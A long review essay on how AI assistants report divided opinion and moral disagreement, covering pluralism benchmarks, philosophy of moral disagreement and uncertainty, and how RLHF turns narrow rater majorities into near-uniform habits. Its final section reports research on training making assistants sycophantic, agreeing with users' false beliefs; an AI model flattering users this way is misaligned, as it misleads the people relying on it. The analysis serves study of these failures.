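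These are large errors. Someone who guessed an even split every time would have been off by at most 17 points, because the researchers had picked closely divided items. The models didn't have that information, but an AI reporting how opinion divides wouldn't have it either when a user asked a new question.

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 40 cases in which a conventional model and a reasoning model gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's estimate was based on all annotators applying the guidelines in the same way, while the conventional model's estimate took into account how their backgrounds might differ. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

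On the divided items, asking a model directly for the share did better in 98% of comparisons than asking it the question ten times and counting its answers. A model's varied answers are therefore a poor substitute for a poll. Data from real people helped more on most of the datasets. On the divided chatbot replies, a small model trained on thousands of human labels was off by only 9 points.

Predicting that people will disagree may be easier than predicting how. In *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues trained models to flag arguments whose underlying values four annotators would interpret differently. The best model had an F1 score of 0.80, where 1 means it flagged every disputed case and nothing else. Random guessing scored 0.51. Predicting each annotator's labels separately and then comparing them scored at most 0.36. An assistant might therefore be able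 to warn users reliably that a question is contested even if it can't say how opinion divides.

### How much of the range models cover

A reporter also has to mention the views that people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested eight models on 60 questions, including whether social media harms young people. Each of 1,208 people in the United States answered three of the questions in their own words, then rated how well each model's reply represented their view and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it gave the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

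Each model covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints. Even together, the eight models covered only 69%. Of the six viewpoints the researchers found on gun control, OpenAI's o4-mini covered two and the other seven models covered none.

The benchmark was stricter than checking whether a reply mentions each view. Some participants may have given low ratings to replies that described their view accurately but briefly, or that gave equal space to views they rejected.

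The researchers later tested three newer models on the 15 political questions, using an AI judge to predict people's ratings. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini, so newer models didn't reliably cover more views. A bland reply can seem neutral because it leaves out most views, and models with better coverage did tend to look more politically slanted to users in a separate study, although that comparison included only seven models.

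Other benchmarks compare models with what people have written online. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, extracted opinions from about 1,200 Reddit threads and checked how many of them appeared in models' replies. The replies included fewer of these opinions when users revealed their own beliefs. The models were also poor at ranking opinions by popularity, so an assistant could list the right views and still mislead users about how common they are. Reddit's users aren't representative of the public, as Mundada and colleagues acknowledged to their reviewers.

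Language models can mention the subjects people raise more easily than they can convey what people think about them. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), models wrote book reviews in the voices of different people. Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics in human reviews, but all the models covered a considerably smaller share of the reviewers' overall perspectives.

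### Whose opinions count

A split among trainers is rarely worth reporting for its own sake. Developers don't hire raters to be a representative sample of any population, and a user in Brazil who asks about abortion has little reason to care how a company's contractors answered. The split is more useful as a sign that the question is contested and that the assistant should look for a proper survey.

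A model that reports how opinion divides has to choose a population, such as the user's country, the whole world or specialists in the subject. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that a correct overall figure can hide large errors about the groups within it. Suppose a country contains two equally large groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other support a policy. A model that got the groups the wrong way round would still report correctly that 50% of the country supports it. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism and related topics and found only 29 that specified both what the model should do with disagreement and whose opinions it should represent. Only four of those 29 studied coverage of the range of views, and none of the four examined it by country or subgroup.

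Breaking the figures down further makes them less reliable. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but if the pollster divides them into 20 equal groups, the margin for each group is about 14 points. An assistant that described what young rural women think about abortion might be reporting little more than sampling error, or substituting a stereotype for missing data.

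### Which views get in

Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can qualify as reasonable because of its evidence or its popularity. A false belief with a large following could therefore count as reasonable, unless a developer excluded it on other grounds. Requiring good evidence would exclude it, but somebody would then have to judge the evidence, which reporting how opinion divides was supposed to avoid.

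A score can also give small groups too much influence. About 60 people answered each question in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, and some viewpoints belonged to a single person. On universal basic income, o4-mini covered one of six viewpoints, and only one participant (1.7%) held it. The unweighted score gave that person as much influence as the largest group. The study also reports a score that weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 covered four of nine viewpoints, but together only 7% of participants held them, so weighting lowered its score from 0.44 to 0.07. However, weighting also means that ignoring a small minority barely lowers a model's score.

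A model can also improve its coverage just by listing more views. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring validity too, meaning the share of the listed views that people hold. If people hold five views and a reply lists those five plus five that nobody holds, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 50%. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) adds that a longer list is harder to read, and that including one group's view can lower another group's approval of the reply. This matters for Stray's standard, under which the best answer is the one that all sides approve of most.

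An assistant can avoid false balance when it includes a fringe view by saying how few people hold it, but only if someone has counted them.

### Whether a survey answers the question

A survey of researchers measures what researchers believe, but a user who asks whether social media raises anxiety scores wants to know about adolescents. Defenders of reporting the split can reply that expert opinion is often the best evidence a non-expert can get. But the user can't turn a 70% share into a probability without knowing who the experts are and how they reached their views. The assistant usually knows more about this than the user does, so it is better able to estimate the probability. If it reports only the share, it leaves the hardest step to the user.

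The assistant could combine reporting with following the evidence by describing the experts and their sources and then adding its own estimate. A developer who doesn't trust the model's judgment might still forbid the estimate, but the model also needs judgment to decide which surveys to report and who counts as an expert.

Surveys are even less able to answer moral questions. Someone who asks whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat could know exactly how opinion divides and still not know what to do. Public opinion matters more directly to political questions, because in a democracy voters' wishes are one reason for a government to act, but those wishes don't settle whether the resulting law is just.

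### How a reporter would answer the three questions

Asked about social media, the assistant would report the two camps' credences of 0.6 and 0.2 separately, because neither camp holds the average of 0.4. It would also say how large each camp is if anyone had surveyed them, and otherwise say that it didn't know.

If asked about factory-farmed meat, the assistant would say that most people eat meat but wouldn't present this as their considered moral opinion. It would look for surveys about factory farming specifically, and report the views of the general public and moral philosophers separately. If many people who eat the meat also disapprove of how the animals live, the reply should include both facts.

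Abortion suits this approach best, because pollsters in many countries have asked about it for decades. The assistant would name the poll, its date and the population surveyed. It would also break the answers down by circumstance, since many people support legal abortion early in pregnancy but not later. If the user asked which side was right, the assistant would offer to present the best case for either but wouldn't choose between them.

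## Whether moral disagreement counts as factual disagreement does

An assistant can report that people disagree about factory-farmed meat without saying what the disagreement shows. When two diners calculate different amounts for each person's share of a bill, at least one has made a mistake, and each has reason to doubt their own arithmetic. It is less obvious that a meat-eater and a vegetarian should doubt their own views in the same way.

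Fritz and McPherson, in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, contrast two cases. In one, a person calculates that an 18% tip on $45 is $8.10, then learns that many of their friends got $8.20. That person should become less confident. In the other, a person judges that homosexuality is morally permissible, knowing that an enormous number of people, past and present, have judged otherwise. Here it seems reasonable to stay about as confident as before. Feeling surer of the moral judgment can't be the whole explanation, because someone who felt extremely sure of the tip should still become less confident. High stakes don't explain the difference either, because the friends' answer would still be a reason for doubt if the same calculation gave the code for disarming a bomb.

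The contrast concerns pure moral disagreements, which don't rest on any dispute about non-moral facts. Many ordinary disputes aren't pure. Vavova (2014) points out in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* that two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters crime, which is an ordinary factual question. Fritz and McPherson grant the contrast only for the sake of argument and ask whether the nature of moral claims could explain it.

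### Facts, attitudes and standpoints

Moral realists hold that moral claims state facts that don't vary with the speaker. Suppose Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it. On the realist account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, one of them must be mistaken, just as one would be if they disagreed about whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old. A peer's disagreement can therefore be evidence of error.

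Non-cognitivists hold that Jane's judgment is an attitude towards eating meat, such as dislike, and that her dispute with Eric is a clash of attitudes. On the crudest version, the judgment is just a feeling. Evidence can't show that a feeling is false, so Jane needn't become any less sure of her judgment. But Fritz and McPherson object that this version would also permit her to become much surer of it merely because many people reject it. This version also makes it hard to explain why it is irrational to think both that kissing is wrong and that it isn't.

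A more plausible version of non-cognitivism has to account for the thought "I could be wrong about this." Fritz and McPherson imagine Ulf, a utilitarian. To doubt his view, Ulf might suspect that he would reject utilitarianism if he were better informed, more imaginative and more consistent, and be willing to reject it if so. If he can doubt himself in this way, a thoughtful critic gives him a reason to, because the critic may have noticed something that Ulf would accept on reflection. Some non-cognitivists, called quasi-realists, go further and say that moral sentences can be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Disagreement*, they think that calling a sentence true just affirms it.

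Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as a culture's moral code. If Jane and Eric judge from different standpoints, both can be right, and their disagreement isn't evidence that either has made a mistake. If they share a standpoint, one of them has misapplied it, and each has the usual reasons to doubt their own judgment. An assistant that accepted relativism would have to say whose standpoint it was using. It could say firmly that most utilitarians would condemn factory farming, but a user who isn't a utilitarian would still want to know whether to eat factory-farmed meat.

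Fritz and McPherson conclude that only the simplest and least plausible versions of these views easily explain why people may stand firm on moral questions. They suggest that standing firm may itself be morally important. That could explain why people admire someone who defends women's rights in a sexist society, but it doesn't make the defender's beliefs more accurate. It is also unclear why an assistant should show the same resolve. A developer can therefore take moral disagreement seriously without first settling what moral claims are, because disagreement can be a reason for doubt on the more credible versions of all three accounts.

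### Ann and Beth

How much reason a moral disagreement gives someone to doubt their own view depends on who disagrees. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may ever withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions too. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about it.

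Elga compares Ann and Beth's dispute with one between two friends who get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922. Each friend can judge the other's ability from training and past results, without relying on the disputed answer. But Ann's assessment of Beth relies on other questions they also dispute. Elga concludes that Ann doesn't regard Beth as a peer, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to meet Beth halfway. If Beth has been wrong often enough about related questions, her disagreement should even make Ann more confident.

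Beth can say the same about Ann. If they set aside the whole cluster of disputed questions, neither has neutral grounds for calling the other unreliable, but they also lose most of their grounds for calling each other peers.

Conciliationists then have to say what Ann should do when she can't tell how reliable Beth is. Vavova relies on Christensen's answer to the challenger who disputes nearly everything, and holds that Ann must revise her belief only if she has good independent reason to think Beth is at least as likely to be right. A stricter rule would require Ann to revise it unless she has independent reason to think she is more likely to be right, which would give such a challenger too much power. On Vavova's view, Ann may keep her belief, but she has no reason to become more confident in it, because lacking grounds to call Beth a peer doesn't give her grounds to dismiss Beth's opinion.

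The philosopher Nathan King thinks this is too lenient on Ann. He argues that if she has considered whether she is better placed than Beth and can't say, her belief is at least partly undermined.

Vavova's view implies that disagreement matters most between people who otherwise agree. A defender of abortion should be more troubled by an opponent who shares all her other moral opinions than by a political opposite, and least troubled by a homicidal sociopath. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, uses a similar point against Elga. People who disagree about abortion still agree that slavery is wrong and that nobody should torture the innocent for fun. Disputes about animals often divide people who agree about nearly everything else and respect each other's moral thinking. These people have good reason to regard each other as peers, so they may have more reason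 to conciliate about eating meat than opponents in the abortion debate have to conciliate about abortion.

An assistant has learned from many people who think like Ann and many who think like Beth. It can't use Ann's reason for discounting Beth unless it has already taken Ann's side on souls and rights, and it may have done so without anyone choosing it if its training text favoured her side. So neither the assistant nor its developer should treat Beth's answers as errors merely because they fit badly with the rest of what the model has learned.

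### McGrath's argument about moral knowledge

In 2008 the philosopher Sarah McGrath argued that controversial moral beliefs, meaning beliefs about questions that are hotly contested both in applied ethics and in the wider culture, don't amount to knowledge. Her argument, as Sherman (2014) sets it out in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, uses a condition from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. A belief meets the condition if it conflicts with someone else's judgment and the believer has no more reason to suspect the other person of error than themselves. McGrath holds that controversial moral beliefs meet this condition, and that a belief that meets it isn't knowledge.

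The argument doesn't apply to many factual disputes because people can identify experts. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather. McGrath thinks moral questions allow no "independent check" of this kind, or at least no undisputed one. Moral philosophers have studied these questions for longer than most people, but they haven't agreed on answers.

If McGrath is right, the knowledge norm would bar an assistant from flatly asserting that abortion is permissible or that it isn't, but would still allow it to say which is more probable.

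Sherman worries that if everyone is everyone else's moral peer, the equal weight view would make people humble where opinion splits evenly but conformist where it doesn't. For example, Sherman tentatively thinks human cloning is not inherently wrong. A large majority of Americans called it wrong in a 2014 Gallup poll, so Sherman would have to become highly confident of the opposite view. An assistant that followed the same rule would confidently approve of eating meat wherever most people think it acceptable.

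King argues in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (2011) that McGrath's key premise lacks adequate support and is probably false. In reply, McGrath accepted that abolitionists had good reason to think themselves better placed to judge than defenders of slavery, whose financial interests distorted their judgment. That reason doesn't depend on first settling whether slavery is wrong, just as we can recognize most people's stake in finding meat acceptable without first settling whether it is.

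Such reasons are harder to find in an ongoing dispute. Sherman suggests discounting opinions that come from dogmatism, attachment to the status quo or other biases, and argues on these grounds that supporters of same-sex marriage are better placed to judge the issue than its opponents. Cosker-Rowland replies that many supporters are dogmatic too, and that an opinion isn't less reliable just because it favors the status quo.

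Cosker-Rowland also reports an objection to the demand for an undisputed check. Some creationists think the Earth is young and regard their pastors as the experts on its age. They accept that fossils look old but say that God planted them to mislead. No check would satisfy both sides, yet biologists surely know that the Earth is millions of years old. If they can know this without an agreed check, the lack of one can't be enough to rule out moral knowledge.

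### Deferring on moral questions

Kieran Setiya resists the idea that people should give way to others on moral questions at all. He imagines meeting people who share all our non-moral beliefs and are as intelligent as we are, but think it right to kill the innocent brutally for the pleasure of the many. Conciliationism seems to require us to become less sure that this is wrong. Setiya replies that "we should not defer to moral monsters but condemn them."

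Vavova and Cosker-Rowland agree with him about the monsters but deny that conciliationism implies otherwise. Sharing someone's non-moral beliefs is no evidence of reliability about morality, just as being good at arithmetic is no evidence of being good at physics. We have no reason to regard the monsters as moral peers, so conciliationism doesn't require us to move towards their moral views.

Setiya also offers a reason why the person who is right needn't give way. According to Kurth's (2013) review of Setiya's book *Knowing Right from Wrong*, he thinks the evidence for a moral belief ultimately consists of non-moral facts. If an act is wrong because it causes a certain kind of suffering, then evidence of that suffering is evidence that the act is wrong. On this view, only the person who is right about a moral dispute has the evidence on their side, so they can stand firm without arrogance.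 This resembles the right reasons view, and like that view it doesn't help a developer find out who is right. Kurth adds that the links between facts such as suffering and moral conclusions themselves need justification, and finds Setiya's defense of them inadequate.

Another argument for standing firm concerns moral deference, which means holding a moral belief because somebody else holds it. Fritz notes in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement* that many writers find this distinctively problematic, and that their view seems to support standing firm. One concern is that deference violates a person's autonomy, and another is that someone who defers may reach the right answer without understanding why it is right.

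Cosker-Rowland replies that conciliationism doesn't require deference in this sense, because people can lower their confidence, as it requires, without adopting their critics' conclusions. A vegetarian who becomes less sure that eating meat is wrong hasn't taken anyone's word that it is fine, and the doubt may be a first step towards understanding the question better.

The concern about deference applies more directly to users. Someone who stops eating meat because an assistant said eating it was wrong may be unable to explain or defend the new belief. If an assistant gives a moral verdict, it should therefore give its reasons in a form that the user can weigh and reject.

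### Acting under moral uncertainty

People can spread their credence over moral theories just as they can over diagnoses. In a survey that Cosker-Rowland cites, 35% of tenured moral philosophers favored deontology, which centers on duties and rights, 23% consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 12% virtue ethics, which centers on character. The other 30% chose something else. Such a split makes it hard to justify near-certainty in any one theory, although these shares aren't themselves credences.

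Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.3 that animals have strong moral claims and 0.7 that they have none that matter here. A user asks whether to eat a factory-farmed dinner that they would enjoy slightly more than another meal. The extra enjoyment counts for 1 unit, and the harm counts for 20 if animals have strong claims.

| Choice | Animals have strong claims (0.3) | They don't (0.7) | Expected value |
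|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the meat | −19 | +1 | −5 |
| Eat the other meal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of eating the meat is 0.3 × (−19) + 0.7 × 1 = −5, so the assistant should advise the other meal. But it shouldn't assert that animals have strong moral claims, because it thinks they probably don't. Similarly, someone who thinks a mushroom has a 30% chance of being poisonous shouldn't eat it, but should still say that it is probably safe.

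With these numbers, the advice favors the other meal whenever the credence is above 0.05, but the assistant can call strong claims probable only when it is above 0.5. Disagreement among trainers might move the credence from 0.4 to 0.2, or from 0.2 to 0.4, which would change how doubtful the assistant should sound about the claim but not the advice.

The calculation depends heavily on the 20. Moral theories have no common unit, and someone who thought the harm counted for only 2 would eat the meat at a credence of 0.3. Unlikely theories can also dominate the result, since a credence of 0.001 in a theory on which the harm counts for 10,000 would be enough to rule out the dinner. Following whichever theory seems most probable would avoid both problems, but it would ignore a 30% chance of doing something seriously wrong. An assistant could instead show the user the calculation and let them supply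 their own numbers, which would also suit a developer who wants it to withhold its own verdict.

Cosker-Rowland discusses a stricter principle, that an act is permissible only if the person is justified in believing it is. A police officer at a shooting range can't rule out that a cleaner is walking behind the targets, so shooting isn't permissible. If disagreement likewise leaves a meat-eater unjustified in believing that eating meat is permissible, then it isn't. The assistant could then call eating meat wrong despite its credence of 0.3, but it should explain that "wrong" here means wrong given what the person can justifiably believe. The principle also fails when people dispute every option. If neither allowing nor banning abortion is clearly permissible, it forbids a legislature to do either.

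The philosopher Stephen Napier argues for similar caution about abortion and euthanasia. He holds that people who seriously doubt their beliefs shouldn't act on them when doing so might harm or kill a human being. The dinner was an easy case because the user gave up little by choosing the other meal, but the abortion debate has risks on both sides. If the fetus lacks strong moral claims, a ban forces women through pregnancy and birth without adequate justification.

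### How models' moral judgments compare with people's

Whether an assistant can arrive at sensible moral credences is partly an empirical question. The largest of the studies here, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), addresses the narrower question of how well models identify the moral values a text expresses, such as care, fairness or loyalty. Nearly 700 people had made more than 250,000 annotations of texts from social media, news and forums, and three models labeled the same texts. The researchers estimated the correct labels with a version of Dawid and Skene's method, which gives reliable annotators more weight.

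The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. When a value was present, they missed it 19% of the time on average, compared with 53% for people. When a value was absent, they reported it 16% of the time on average, compared with 10% for people. This shows that models are good at recognizing moral language, but not that they can settle moral questions well, because a reader can see that a speech appeals to loyalty without knowing whether loyalty should take priority. The labels treated as correct also came from the annotators, so an error they all shared could have been counted as correct.

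In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models' moral verdicts with people's, using 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly and 51,776 judgments from people who replied. They reworded the dilemmas so that models wouldn't recognize the forum, then asked each model for as many judgments of a dilemma as people had given. They measured the gap between the share of people who called the behavior acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did.

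Models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. The gap grew as consensus fell, reaching about 0.34 for OpenAI's models on the most evenly divided dilemmas. On an exact 50–50 split, a gap of that size means a model gives the same verdict about 84% of the time. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the gap only to about 0.3. The models also appealed to fewer values. Their ten most common made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and under 6% of people's.

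The gap shows that models represent divided opinion badly, but not that their verdicts are wrong. A model that assigned a 60% probability to a person's behavior being acceptable could reasonably answer "acceptable" every time if it had to choose. But a string of identical verdicts looks like certainty to users. The people who comment on one Reddit forum are also not a representative sample of the public or a panel of moral experts.

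Newer models agree well with majority verdicts on a different set of cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 moral questions to people and to seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of them. The researchers also asked which principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, supported some of the verdicts. They scored the overlap between two annotators' choices from 0 (no principles in common) to 1 (the same principles).

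| Question | People with each other | The three leading models with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this act wrong? | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Is this excuse reasonable? | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Machidon and colleagues emphasize that models and people give different reasons for the same verdicts. But people's reasons overlap with models' reasons only slightly less than with other people's. The larger difference is that the models resemble each other more than people do, in both their reasons and their verdicts. The leading three models agreed with each other on verdicts 91% of the time. When several assistants give the same moral answer, a user should therefore give them much less weight than several independent opinions. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer.

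### Calibration without an outcome

No event will show whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, so the bet that Botas and colleagues use to define expressed confidence would never pay out on such a claim. Nor can anyone check whether 70% of the moral claims that a model makes with 0.7 confidence are true. Without some other test, these confidence numbers are little help in deciding how far to trust the model.

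One option is to compare the model's confidence in a moral claim with the share of people who agree with it, similar to Russo and colleagues' measure. This is easy to test, but a model would pass if it perfectly matched opinion in a society that approved of slavery.

A better target might be what people would think after careful reflection. Researchers could have a varied group study and discuss the best arguments on a question for several days, then record what they concluded. A model's 0.7 would mean that such groups accept about 70% of the claims it rates at 0.7. This fits Ulf's kind of self-doubt, because it measures whether a judgment would survive better thinking. Realists would object that careful people can agree and still be wrong. The choice of participants and arguments would also affect the result.

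A model's consistency can also be tested without knowing the moral truth. A model can't consistently have a credence of 0.3 that animals have strong moral claims and 0.6 that eating meat is wrong because they have such claims, since the second implies the first. Its credence also shouldn't change when a user rewords the question. A model with consistent but mistaken beliefs could pass both tests, but failing them would show that its credences can't be trusted.

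Ordinary calibration still applies to the factual parts of a moral question, such as how often hens on a given type of farm break bones. An assistant could give percentages for those parts and describe in words how it weighs the moral arguments. If it tells a user there is a 30% chance that animals have strong moral claims, it should explain that the figure is a judgment about the arguments, because a percentage alone suggests a record of tested forecasts that doesn't exist.

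## What training does with raters who disagree

Raters influence an assistant only through training, and the usual method turns their votes into a single score for each answer. It then pushes the assistant towards the highest-scoring answers, so the assistant can end up almost always giving an answer that only a narrow majority of raters preferred.

### From a 60–40 vote to a 98% habit

A reward model gives each answer a number, its reward. Developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If a is A's reward and b is B's, the standard formula uses the logistic function:

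P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the rewards are equal, A has a 0.5 probability of winning, and that probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Solving for A's lead gives a − b = ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of A winning. If 60% of raters prefer A, the lead that best fits their votes is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

At this point the closeness of the vote survives as a small lead. Developers then train the assistant to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty discourages the assistant from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Its size is a strength, β, multiplied by a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities have moved. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the assistant gives A with probability p after starting at p₀. Training then maximizes:

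p·a + (1 − p)·b − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + (a − b)/β

The assistant's final log-odds are therefore its starting log-odds plus the raters' log-odds divided by β. If it starts at even odds, its starting log-odds are zero. A β of 0.1 then multiplies the raters' log-odds by ten, which turns their odds of 1.5 to 1 into 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. The assistant then gives A about 98% of the time. If β is 1, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1 and it gives A 60% of the time.

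| Raters who prefer A | A's share with β = 1 | With β = 0.5 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Without any penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to make the assistant always give A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) add, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, that even a penalty strength of 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the assistant starts out giving both answers equally often. If 60% of raters prefer A but the assistant starts out giving A 20% of the time, training would raise that only to 27%. Real models often start far from even. When the researchers had Llama-2-7B write pairs of answers, it usually assigned nearly all the probability to one of the two, perhaps because longer answers are less probable than short ones.

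Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes the assistant match the reward model's probabilities exactly. In tests on two small models, a practical version reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%.

Even if the assistant's answers matched the split among raters exactly, a user who asked about abortion could still get a flat verdict, so the match wouldn't give any single answer the right confidence. Raters also judge an answer's wording. If 60% of them prefer a hedged reply to a firm one, the same training produces an assistant that hedges 98% of the time, regardless of how they divide over abortion.

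The formula also can't distinguish disagreement from indecision. A lead of 0.41 fits both a group in which 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B, and a group in which every rater chooses A 60% of the time.

### Comparisons that split the raters

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned how close the vote was. But when developers keep only the majority's choice, the training data records a 60–40 vote simply as a win for A. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested what reward models learn from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had rated each pair of replies. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

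Most of these disagreements had little to do with contested questions. In the samples the researchers examined, reply length played a part in 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous requests played a part in about a fifth, and errors in 14% and 24% respectively. None of the researchers' ten categories was a difference of moral or political opinion, although disputes over whether and how to refuse a request came close. A split vote is therefore weak evidence that a question is contested.

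Reward models favored one reply about as decisively when raters had split as when they had agreed. One model, trained to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, scored the two replies an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite replies. The gap was smaller, at 0.86 points, for pairs that most raters had called a tie.

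The researchers also checked whether a small gap could identify the split pairs. They used a score that equals 1 if every split pair has a smaller gap than every agreed pair, and 0.5 if the gaps identify split pairs no better than chance. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority's choice didn't help, so keeping the votes isn't enough if the model still gives each reply a single number.

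Reward models that predicted a spread of ratings for each reply were better at identifying pairs of replies that split raters. The researchers' own versions scored between 0.58 and 0.65 on this task, and they predicted which reply raters preferred about as accurately as ordinary reward models. A developer could use such a model to find divisive comparisons and handle them separately, but would still miss many.

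AI judges, which developers use to test models and sometimes to train them, can also fail to reflect disagreement among people. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that had divided people and 73% of those on which people agreed. Judges can also favor one kind of reply. For ambiguous requests, one gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations, but 6.9 to replies that asked the user what they meant. Replacing raters with such a judge would remove the visible disagreement but keep a preference for one way of handling ambiguous requests.

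### Groups hidden in the average

A single score also hides differences between raters. Suppose half of them always prefer a reply saying that abortion should be legal, and the other half always prefer one saying that it should be banned. The pooled vote is even, so both replies get the same reward, as they would if every rater were indifferent.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects ratings but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's count is, in effect, the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

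Under this rule, the winning reply can be nobody's first choice. Suppose the same raters also compare a survey of both sides and an evasive reply. Each half of the raters ranks its own verdict first, the survey second, the evasive reply third and the opposing verdict last. Both verdicts get 50% of the votes against every rival. The survey gets 50% against each verdict but 100% against the evasive reply, so it wins with an average of 67%. Without the evasive reply, the two verdicts and the survey would all tie at 50%. Whether training makes an assistant reticent about abortion could therefore depend on whether raters also saw a reply worse than the survey.

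A rater who wanted the assistant to endorse legal abortion, for example, could exploit this by dishonestly ranking the survey below the evasive reply, which would lower the survey's score.

Comparisons also don't show how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose raters are mostly students from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. Most users benefit slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to pay for college. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

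They propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, and they tested this on a dataset in which half the ratings judged helpfulness and half judged harmlessness. The ranges revealed that the data mixed two standards, although the model was not given this information. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behavior, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Ranking replies by the low end of their ranges reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. On a contested question, this ranking would favor replies that few raters strongly dislike, much as Stray's standard does.

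### Why rewarding approval produces agreement

The reward model receives the user's message but not the rater's identity. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the opinion in the message, the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze when this makes an assistant more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

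The two-answer formula shows how training amplifies a slight preference. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user's false belief to one that corrects it. With β at 0.1, an assistant that initially agreed half the time would agree 88% of the time after training. One that initially agreed 10% of the time would reach 45%, and one that started at 1% would reach only 7%. Training therefore increases agreement with false beliefs most when the assistant was initially unsure, as it may well be on contested questions.

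A developer might balance the data by collecting equal numbers of messages from supporters and opponents of legal abortion, but if raters favor agreement with the user in both halves, the reward model still learns to agree with everyone. Raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues expect the second cause to be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, but they haven't tested this.

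Training can favor correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. When training pushes the assistant gently, the direction depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, so one lopsided vote can outweigh many close ones. Suppose 55% of raters favor agreement in each of nine comparisons, but 95% favor correction in the tenth. The average is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or about −0.11, so training favors correction. Under stronger pressure, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can reverse this.

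To see how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had averaged higher. It became less common on the rest, which were most of the prompts, so rewards can also teach an assistant to correct people.

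Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with the user that would stop training from increasing that agreement. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to decide which beliefs are false. Making that decision is feasible for a wrong date but not for an opinion about abortion.

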